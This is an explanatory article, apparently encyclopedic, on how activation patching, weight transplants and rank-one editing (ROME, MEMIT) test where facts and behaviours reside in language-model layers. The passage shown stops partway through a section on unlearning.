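# Layer-targeted editing and patching of language models as a test of where behaviour resides

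## What editing and patching a layer can test

Layer-targeted editing and patching are methods used in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. A researcher changes one part of a language model, such as a single layer, leaves the rest alone, and observes the effect on a behaviour such as recalling a fact, lying, or refusing a dangerous request. Whether a change in the behaviour shows that it resides in that part depends on what exactly the researcher changed and on what "resides" means.

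Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe the usual form of the argument. A researcher uses a heuristic to choose a candidate location, runs the model on a set of inputs, collects and edits its internal activity at that location, and lets the model generate new outputs. If the outputs shift in the expected direction, the researcher counts this as evidence that the location is responsible for the behaviour. Finding such locations could have practical uses. If a few parts of a model carried its truthfulness, an operator could monitor those parts. Knowing which weights store a false or outdated fact would also seem to help in overwriting it, an assumption that *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) finds in much of the earlier work.

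### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A mid-sized model with seven billion weights may have 32 layers.

Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between token positions using attention heads, often 32 per layer. Each head computes how strongly the current position should draw on each earlier one, then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. The MLP block processes each position separately. Its neurons respond to patterns in the vector at that position, and each active neuron adds its own vector, scaled by how active it is.

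Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it, and the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the update in simplified form:

$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + a + b$$

Here $x_{\text{in}}$ is the residual stream at one token position as it enters a layer, and $x_{\text{out}}$ is the stream passed to the next layer. The vector $a$ is the attention block's output, computed from this position and earlier ones, and $b$ is the MLP block's output, computed from this position alone. In most real models, the attention block adds its output to the stream first, the MLP block takes the sum as input, and each block's input is rescaled beforehand. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary,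 then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. This whole run is called a forward pass. To write an answer, the model runs one forward pass per token, adding each new token to the text before the next pass.

The additive form of the residual stream makes local experiments possible. A researcher can replace one head's contribution to the sum and leave the others in place. Heads, layers, MLP blocks and neurons can therefore all serve as components, meaning parts of a model that can be changed on their own. The additive form also creates the main difficulty, because the stream at layer 20 contains everything that earlier layers have added, and a signal detected there may have entered at layer 3.

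### Base models, tuned models and adapters

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers or dangerous requests paired with refusals.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of a model's weights but not their number or arrangement, so the base and tuned models share an architecture, and every head or neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. The pair is useful for experiments because any difference in their behaviour on the same input comes from the difference between their weights, $\Delta\theta = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$. However, the two models rarely differ in only one behaviour. Training a model to refuse may also change its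 tone, formatting and answer length.

A cheaper kind of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, comes up repeatedly in this field. The method, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a weight matrix $\theta_0$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns becomes

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \theta_B\theta_A$$

where $\theta_B$ has $k$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $\theta_A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 1 adjusts 8,192. Since $\theta_B$ usually starts at zero, training begins from the unmodified model, and afterwards the adapter can merge into the original matrix, which leaves the architecture as it was. An adapter attaches to particular matrices, so a researcher can also choose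 to train it in one layer and nowhere else.

### Four interventions

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run or another model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model completes with "Rome". To find the components that process the landmark, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of every MLP block. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, but replaces one block's output with the saved output from that block. All later components compute from the altered residual stream. The researcher records how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeats this for the next block.

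Patching leaves the weights unchanged and its effect ends with the forward pass, so a longer answer requires a fresh patch at each new token. What the experiment can detect depends on the choice of prompts. A component that encodes only that the sentence is in English has much the same output for both landmarks, so patching it does little, however important it may be. The result also depends on the depth of the patch. A late component in the Louvre run receives the results of all earlier layers, so patching its output can restore "Paris" even if an earlier layer retrieved the fact.

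*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced a variant called cross-model activation patching, which keeps the prompt the same and changes the model. The researcher gives one prompt to a base model and to its tuned version, then copies a component's output from one model into the same component of the other.

In a weight transplant, by contrast, the donor supplies weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copy the weights of a single head or neuron from a tuned model into the same place in the base model, leave all other weights unchanged, and run the result on the same input. For a neuron, they copy both the weights that determine when it becomes active and those that determine what it then adds to the stream. The resulting hybrid model keeps the change for every input until someone restores the original weights.

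A patch carries over a component's output, including whatever the donor's earlier layers contributed to it, whereas a transplant carries over only the component's rule for turning input into output, which is then applied to what the base model's earlier layers produce. Both create a combination that no training process produced, and it may behave unlike either original model. *Represented but misread* (2026), which patches between base and fine-tuned checkpoints, includes the same caution.

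A local edit is also a lasting change to chosen weights, but it doesn't need a donor. The new values come from a calculation or from training towards a target. One might compute a change to a single MLP matrix that makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris, or train an adapter on a handful of heads until the model's answers become more truthful. All other weights stay frozen, but the optimisation can give the chosen ones any values that reach the target, including values that ordinary training would never have produced. This freedom is why local edits succeed so often, and it is also a reason to be careful when interpreting their success.

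Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. The input and all other weights stay the same, and the change lasts only while the researcher keeps the override in place. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network and later layers may never have received a stream with that part missing. Ablation is less selective than patching because it removes everything the component was carrying, including both the language of the sentence and the landmark.

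### Sufficiency, necessity, specificity and recovery

A component is sufficient for a behaviour if changing it alone produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour disappears without its contribution. Researchers call the run that shows the behaviour "clean" and the run that lacks it "corrupted". Patching a component's clean output into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, while patching its corrupted output into the clean run tests necessity, as ablation does. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other, because two heads that can each do a job alone are each sufficient but not necessary, while two heads that have to work together are each necessary but not sufficient.

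Specificity means that the change affects the target behaviour and little else. If an edit meant to make the model place the Colosseum in Paris also makes it place the Pantheon and the Trevi Fountain there, its specificity is low, and it has probably altered something broader than one fact. Testing for this requires prompts whose answers should stay the same, both related and unrelated to the target.

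How much of a behaviour an intervention restores is usually a matter of degree. The recovery score expresses it as the share of the gap between two runs or models that the intervention closes:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $m$ is the researcher's chosen measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". In an invented example, the clean Louvre run gives +3 and the corrupted Colosseum run gives −5. If patching one MLP block raises the Colosseum run to +1, the recovery score is (1 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means full restoration. For a pair of models, the base model replaces the corrupted run and the tuned model replaces the clean run.

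The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the patched run had reached +5, the score would have been 1.25, which Zhao treats as a sign that the patched site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation. When the gap in the denominator is small, slight measurement noise changes the score a lot. A score of 0.75 also does not mean that the block holds three quarters of the behaviour, because two components that can each produce the whole behaviour will both score 1.

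The choice of measure can also change the results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference used above, because probabilities can hide components that work against the correct answer. Probabilities also respond unevenly to changes in logits, so adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. But a logit difference can mislead too. A patch that simply damages the model will lower the logit of the wrong answer the model had favoured, which improves the difference without making the model any better at the right answer.

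### Control, use and encoding

If an intervention achieves a high recovery score with few side effects, researchers may take the result to support any of three claims, which differ considerably in strength.

The weakest claim is that the behaviour can be controlled at this component. A successful intervention establishes this almost by definition for the prompts tested, and Wang and Veitch call it localisation in a "tautological" sense. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "control handle" in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A control site is a place where a change can steer a behaviour, and a model may have many for the same behaviour.

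Evidence that a component is sufficient for a behaviour does not establish the stronger claim that the model normally uses it, since the model may ordinarily take another route. Necessity tests come closer, but a backup component can take over when the researcher disables the usual one. The intervention may also create the route that produces the behaviour. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patched activations can lie outside the range the model produces by itself and can switch on pathways that are dormant in normal operation. The output may then match the researcher's hypothesis for a reason unrelated to how the model usually works.

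The third claim is that the component is a storage site, meaning its weights encode the behaviour. Sun and colleagues point out that a component can matter a great deal during a run because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if its own weights contain nothing specific to the behaviour. Their weight transplant tests the claim more directly than patching does, but a successful transplant shows only that the weights carry part of the difference between two particular models. The behaviour still depends on the rest of the base model.

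A hypothetical example shows how a control site can differ from a storage site. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to reply in French whenever a code word appears in the prompt. A neuron in layer 3 has learned to detect the word and add a signal to the residual stream. A head in layer 15, which fine-tuning did not change, carries the signal to the position where the reply begins. Patching that head's output from the tuned model into the base model produces French, and ablating the head in the tuned model restores English. Judging by both tests, the behaviour seems to reside in the head. But transplanting the head's weights into the base model has no effect, because they are the same in both models and the base model has no signal for the head to carry. Transplanting the neuron's weights does make the base model reply in French, so the neuron is the storage site and the head is a control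 site that the tuned model uses. If someone then trains an adapter on an unrelated head in layer 22 until the base model replies to the code word in French, that head is also a control site, but the edit provides no evidence about how the tuned model came to reply in French.

### Random controls and judged text

The head in layer 22 is why researchers need matched random controls, which apply the same intervention to randomly chosen components of the same number and kind. If a researcher edits 16 selected heads and the behaviour changes, they should compare the result with edits to other sets of 16 heads, because training that many heads almost anywhere in the model may be enough to produce the behaviour. Wang and Veitch do not consider a behaviour usefully localised if editing the chosen place works no better than editing a random one.

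The comparison must also match the effort spent on the edit at each location. If the researcher tunes the intervention carefully at the favoured location and applies it unchanged elsewhere, that alone will make the favoured location do better. One random set is too few for comparison, because the chosen set has a 1 in 2 chance of beating it by luck. The chance of beating all of 20 random sets by luck is 1 in 21. Even a clear advantage over random sets shows only that the location is better than most for this intervention. An intervention there may control the behaviour without the behaviour being stored there.

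How an experiment measures behaviour matters as much as which layer it changes. Many experiments score a model by the probabilities it assigns to answers the researcher wrote in advance, which is quick and exact. But these probabilities can improve while the model's replies stay the same. Suppose an edit raises the probability of a prepared true answer from 0.1% to 0.4% and leaves the prepared false answer at 0.2%. The model now ranks the true answer above the false one, but it will almost always write something else, which may well be false.

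Measuring only the next token can also mislead, because following an instruction or keeping up a lie takes a whole reply, and a patch that changes the first word may no longer affect the second sentence. A more convincing test for such behaviours is to let the model write freely and have people, or another model, judge the text. In a study of truthfulness, the judges must rate whether the replies are informative as well as true, since a model that declines to answer anything never states a falsehood.

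## Factual recall and the layer where a fact is edited

Simple facts are convenient for testing what a local edit reveals, because a fact has a short right answer and a researcher can easily invent a wrong one. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching to find the layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They then edited a layer in that range, and when the model gave the new answer, they took this as confirmation that such layers store facts. A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that patching and editing do not identify the same layers for individual facts.

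### Causal tracing

The patching method, causal tracing, needs three runs of the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al.) uses the example prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and the researcher saves the internal states at every layer and token position. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before they enter the first layer. The rest of the prompt is unchanged and still calls for a city, but the noise removes most of the information about the landmark, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

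The restored run begins with the same noise, but at one layer and one token position the researcher puts back the state saved from the clean run. All later layers then compute from it. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, the restored state carried information about the landmark that the later layers could use. A state that raised the probability to 0.462, halfway back to its value in the clean run, would have a recovery score of 0.5. Repeating the restored run for every layer and position maps where the information is during the run.

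Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoration helped in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the prediction is computed from the state there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the state at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

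To separate the effects of the MLP and attention blocks, the researchers restored the outputs of each type alone. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. The researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at once because a single block's output usually had a negligible effect. A peak "at layer 17" in such a map therefore refers to a stretch of layers around 17.

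A further experiment gives better evidence that the MLP blocks themselves contribute to recall. Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at an early layer but froze the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. The early state then lost most of its effect, whereas states from higher layers kept theirs. Freezing the attention blocks produced no such contrast. They therefore proposed that the middle MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies what is needed to the end of the prompt.

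### ROME's rank-one edit

Causal tracing changes activations, so it cannot by itself show what the weights encode. To study the weights, the same team treated the second matrix of an MLP block, $W$, as a memory. The activations of the block's neurons form a key, $k$, which represents the subject. $W$ turns this key into a value, $v = Wk$, which the block adds to the residual stream. The team's Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) writes one new key-value pair into this memory.

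Suppose that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit to many such pairs, with the keys as columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as columns of $V$. Setting the derivative of the squared error $\|WK-V\|^2$ to zero gives

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

ROME looks for a matrix $\hat W$ that still fits the old pairs as closely as possible but maps a chosen key $k_*$ exactly to a new value $v_*$:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat WK-V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat Wk_*=v_*$$

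A vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac12\|\hat WK-V\|^2-\Lambda^\top(\hat Wk_*-v_*)$ to zero gives

$$\hat WKK^\top = VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k_*^\top$, and therefore

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

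The expression for $\Lambda$ follows from multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ and requiring the result to equal $v_*$. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Nobody can list the keys a model has stored, so ROME estimates $C$, up to a constant that cancels out, from the keys that occur when the model processes a sample of Wikipedia.

A small invented case shows what $C$ does. Let $W$ be the two-by-two identity matrix, and let the memory hold four copies of the key $(1,0)$ and one of the key $(0,1)$. Then

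$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new key is $k_*=(1,1)$. At present the matrix maps it to $(1,1)$, and the edit should map it to $v_*=(1,3)$. The gap is $(0,2)$, $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(0.25,1)$, and the denominator is $0.25+1=1.25$, so $\Lambda=(0,1.6)$. The edited matrix is

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}$$

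It maps $(1,1)$ to $(1,3)$, as required. The output moves by 0.4 for the common key and by 1.6 for the rare key. Moving both by 1 would also have met the requirement, but the total squared error on the five old entries would have been 5 instead of 3.2.

In a real model, ROME computes $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activity at the subject's last token over texts that put different random words before the subject. It then optimises $v_*$ so that the model produces the new answer when the block outputs $v_*$ at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues a phrase such as "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a landmark.

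The algebra uses the layer's current output for the key and the output that should replace it, but not the origin of the old fact. It would therefore write the new pair just as exactly into a layer that had contributed nothing to "Seattle". Whether the rest of the model then responds properly to the new value has to be tested by experiment.

To test this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. Each comes with paraphrases, which should produce the new answer after the edit, and with prompts about similar subjects, which should not. On 7,500 of these records in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one in 100.0% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer remained more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1%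 before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also reached 100.0% on the original prompt, but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. ROME's edits also affected longer generated text. After an edit placing Pierre Curie in medicine, the model wrote of his work with "a fellow physician" and still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

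ROME writes one fact into one layer. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to thousands of facts and several layers with a method called MEMIT. They used tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion weights.

MEMIT first finds, for each fact, the change in the residual stream at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layers 3 through 8 in order. The edit to layer 3 aims to supply a sixth of this change, and MEMIT runs the model again to measure how much of the change remains. The edit to layer 4 aims to supply a fifth of the remainder, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8, which aims to supply whatever is left. In general, the target for layer $l$ is the remaining change divided by $L-l+1$, where $L$ is the last layer edited. If every layer met its target exactly, all six would contribute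 equally.

Within a layer, the update for a whole batch is

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, those of $R$ are the changes wanted in their outputs, and $C_0$ plays the part of $C$, with a weight that sets how strongly to protect old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference from ROME as the treatment of the new facts: ROME requires an exact match, while MEMIT accepts a least-squares compromise between new and old. In the two-dimensional example, this formula would move the second coordinate of the output from 1 to about 2.1 instead of 3, because it treats the new pair as one more entry beside the five old ones.

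The compromise made large batches of edits possible. After MEMIT was used to edit 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J, the model gave the intended answer 96.7% of the time. When ROME was used to edit the facts in one after another, the rate was 21.0%.

### Whether tracing predicts a successful edit

Both methods used layers chosen from tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where a model stores an individual fact, then an edit at layer 6, for example, should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer. Hase and colleagues found that for many facts in GPT-J the effect peaked well outside the usual editing range, such as at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME still appeared to edit these facts successfully.

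They tested the relationship on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact they applied ROME separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and compared the result with the tracing effect at the same layer, restoring five neighbouring MLP outputs at a time. They measured success with a rewrite score:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

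Here $p$ is the probability of the false answer that the edit is meant to install. The score is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the false answer becomes certain.

At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits at that layer worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

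Much of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the contrast between layer 28 and the other layers, because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tried except layer 28. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is also little left for tracing to predict. But the result does not depend on these high scores. When the researchers scored paraphrases instead, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, leaving much more to explain, and tracing added just 2.4 points. The conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL, on zsRE, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect location to matter.

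One could object that tracing and ROME have different goals, since tracing recovers a true answer and ROME installs a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four other editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. They tried each with ROME, with MEMIT on five layers, and with fine-tuning of one or five layers under a limit on how much any weight could change. One example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and its true completion is "Spain".

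| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | What the edit does | Largest gain from adding tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the usual problem) | Intact | Raises the probability of "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Raises the answer the model gives when the subject is noised | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Lowers the probability of "Spain" | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Raises the probability of "Spain" | 1.1 points |
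| Fact Forcing | Noised | Raises the probability of "Spain" | 3.2 points |

The gains are the additional percentage points of variance in rewrite score explained beyond the choice of layer. The poor result for Fact Erasure is notable because knowing where a fact is stored would seem most useful for removing it, the goal of unlearning methods.

Fact Forcing is the editing task most similar to tracing, since both add noise to the subject and try to recover the true answer. Tracing added 2.7 points for fine-tuning one layer and 3.2 for fine-tuning five, but only 0.3 for ROME and 0.9 for MEMIT. The noise seems to account for the improvement, because Fact Amplification has the same target and objective and differs only in leaving the subject intact.

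It is unclear why the gain is still so small. A likely reason is that tracing restores only the state the model produced in the clean run, whereas an edit can give a layer any output that later layers will turn into "Spain". An edit can therefore make a layer supply the answer even if its clean state carried almost nothing about Spain. Matching the prompt and the target does not remove this difference.

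### Where information passes and where an answer can be imposed

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a run, which is a separate question from where editing the weights can change the model's answer. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at layer 5 can add a signal for "Paris" strong enough to outweigh what layers 16 to 20 later add for "Seattle". An edit at layer 21 can do the same after those layers have contributed.

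Meng and colleagues had made a related conjecture a year earlier, that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one of them is little evidence of which layer held the original. They cited a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, which they read as showing that layers can be exchanged with little change in behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model, in which case it would be surprising if it did not matter where information enters. Neither paper establishes how far layers are interchangeable.

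ROME shows that many layers are control sites for a fact and that an MLP matrix can store a new association, but it does not show that the matrix stored the old one. Tracing does not establish storage either, because a restored state also carries contributions from earlier layers. The experiment with frozen MLP outputs comes closer, because it shows that computation in the middle blocks is needed to turn an early subject state into the answer. But its result covers a range of layers and is averaged over facts, and it does not identify weights that hold a particular fact.

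Tracing may also not assign a fact to a stable layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the traced layer for the Space Needle moved from 18 to 14 when "is located in downtown" became "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three wordings about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few cases, but the traced layer should not change with the phrasing if it stores the fact, though it could if the information only happens to pass through it.

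### The case for locating before editing

The best argument for locating facts before editing them is that tracing was useful at a coarser level than individual facts. It pointed to MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, which proved a good place to edit. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last subject token. Generalisation to paraphrases peaked at layer 18, within the range tracing had highlighted, while edits at other tokens generalised poorly or also affected other subjects. Editing the late attention blocks, where tracing had found its other peak, made the model merely repeat the new answer. The rewrite score misses most of this because it only measures whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt.

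Hase and colleagues accept part of this defence. They agree that tracing revealed the role of early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token, and that ROME works better on average when it edits those layers. But a method can be right on average without showing how facts differ from one another.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary models, which write from left to right, with diffusion models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. They found the same early-to-middle MLP site at the last subject token in newer models of both kinds, the left-to-right Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 and the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. Editing also worked best at that token in both diffusion models. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and the success of MEMIT were strongly correlated across layers, with a rank correlation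 of 0.98. In Dream, the tracing effect declined after the middle layers without a matching decline in editing success. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by direct measurement rather than from the traces.

The weakness of this defence is that researchers who can try edits at several layers do not need tracing to find the best one. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) applied a refined version of ROME at every layer for every fact in several datasets, and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The single layer did almost as well. On CounterFact in Llama-2, it reached a rewrite accuracy of 99.95%, against 100% for the best layer per fact. On a harder dataset of biographies, the single layer reached 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% in Gemma 3, and the best layer per fact reached 89.0% and 93.0%, while the layer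 chosen by tracing reached only 68.9% and 68.2%. The choice of layer clearly matters, but tracing can point to a poor one, and a trial on a sample of other facts usually finds a good one.

Tracing is still used. *Moir* (2026) selects layers for MEMIT with it, and reports that the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so a location found in a base model may not suit its tuned version. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces general rules rather than single facts. The tracing effect peaks in earlier layers for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule than for worked instances of it, and the method assigns its edits to groups of layers accordingly. This use of location is more promising than looking for the one layer that holds a single fact, but a fair test would compare the traced groups with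 other groups of the same size.

### Free generation and newer models

The dispute over layers concerned GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both small and old by 2026, and relied mostly on the probabilities of prepared answers. Later evaluations had edited models generate their own answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had answered wrongly. On average, the edited models answered 38.5% of these questions correctly, whereas earlier work had typically reported success rates of about 96%. GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added components, did very badly and lowered the average. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

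Two practices in the older evaluations explain most of the gap. One is teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer while scoring each next token, so an early mistake doesn't affect later tokens. The other is cutting off the reply at the length of the expected answer. Yang and colleagues tested these effects separately on 3,000 questions in Llama-3-8b. With both practices, ROME scored 98.5%. The score was 96.7% when the model had to continue from its own tokens, and 95.4% when another model judged the answers instead of a count of matching tokens. When the model could also write until it stopped on its own, the score fell to 47.8%.

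So the edited answer usually appeared, but problems arose in the text that followed it. A model edited to name the first Nobel laureate in physics wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Other edited models continued with irrelevant or false statements. The damage was smaller on CounterFact, the dataset used in the original dispute, where ROME kept between 83.6% and 87.7% in the three models tested. *CRANE* (2026) reports a further problem in models that work with images and write out their reasoning. An edit looks nearly perfect under teacher forcing, but the model's freely written reasoning rejects the new fact.

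Making many edits in a row is harder still. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive single edits, ROME's success rate was 0.1% in all three models and MEMIT's was no higher than 0.2%. The models also lost nearly all their accuracy on unrelated questions. *ALOE* (2026) reports a similar collapse of both methods on CounterFact in Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, over up to 1,301 edits. *KLOD* (2026) shows that editing can avoid this collapse. Its newer method, which is designed to preserve the model's predictions for everything except the target, made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. In a sample of 500, the model wrote the new answer exactly in 99.6% of cases, and its general capability score fell only from 62.1 to 60.8.

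Stronger models also make better use of an edited fact than older tests suggested. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited recent models and then asked them, in ordinary chat, questions that combine the new fact with another one. If an edit changes someone's employer, for example, a question might ask where the new employer has its headquarters. In Qwen3.5-9B, ROME scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the edited fact and MEMIT 60.8, compared with 6.4 for the unedited model. Most of ROME's answers scored at one extreme or the other, with 56.7% receiving the top mark and 24.2% the bottom one. Most of the correct answers worked through the two facts in order, so they depended largely on the model's general ability to reason.

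In the same experiments, the edits also affected other facts about the edited subject. When asked about a different property of that subject, Qwen3.5-9B preferred the newly installed answer to the correct one in 67% of cases after ROME and 75% after MEMIT, up from 6% before editing. When asked about the edited property of a different subject, it did so in only about 18% of cases. For example, an edit that changes the Space Needle's city to Paris could also make the model prefer "Paris" when asked who designed it. The edits tied the answer much more to the subject's name than to the relation, which is consistent with ROME building its key from the subject alone.

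Part of the problem comes from the optimisation rather than the layer. ROME and MEMIT usually search for the new value in very large steps, and Ye and colleagues found that the resulting vectors lie far outside the range the model normally produces. Reducing the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 brought the vectors back into range. With that change alone, MEMIT did better on every measure than a version with three sets of added constraints modelled on the stages of factual recall.

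Park and Jo found a similar effect with longer answers. On one-token answers, MEMIT succeeded in 98% of cases in Llama-3 and 92% in LLaDA, judged by the text each model wrote. On four-token answers, Llama-3 still reached 89%, but LLaDA fell to 27%. LLaDA's rate fell because the edit was optimised only for a fully masked answer, while LLaDA fills in an answer step by step and so also has to work from partly completed ones. Including partly completed answers in the optimisation raised LLaDA's success from 27% to 73%, with the edits in the same layers.

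## Unlearning and the layers that look facts up

Unlearning means making a trained model lose particular knowledge, such as someone's address or a dangerous technique, without training a new model from scratch. It demands more of a local edit than replacing a fact does, because it fails if the old knowledge can come back, whereas an edit that changes a model's answer from "Seattle" to "Paris" counts as a success even if "Seattle" survives somewhere in the weights. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but they blame the way tracing picks components. They report that edits are more robust in components picked for their role in recall.

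### Lookup and extraction

Guo and colleagues divide recall into two stages, similar to those Meng and colleagues had proposed. In the lookup stage, early MLP blocks add a signal at a player's name, such as one for basketball. In the extraction stage, later attention heads and MLP blocks turn that signal into an answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, both rank components by their effect on the final answer. They should therefore favour extraction components, which act directly on the logits. Training only these components might stop the model from answering "basketball" to one kind of prompt but leave the signal in the residual stream, where any other route could still use it.

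The team located the lookup components by hand in three models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For the Sports Facts dataset, which pairs each of 1,567 athletes with one of three sports, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations after each layer. Probe accuracy rose steeply across layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, so the team treated the MLP blocks in those layers as the lookup components. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected the signal, but the team left them out because researchers had previously attributed fact lookup mainly to MLP blocks.

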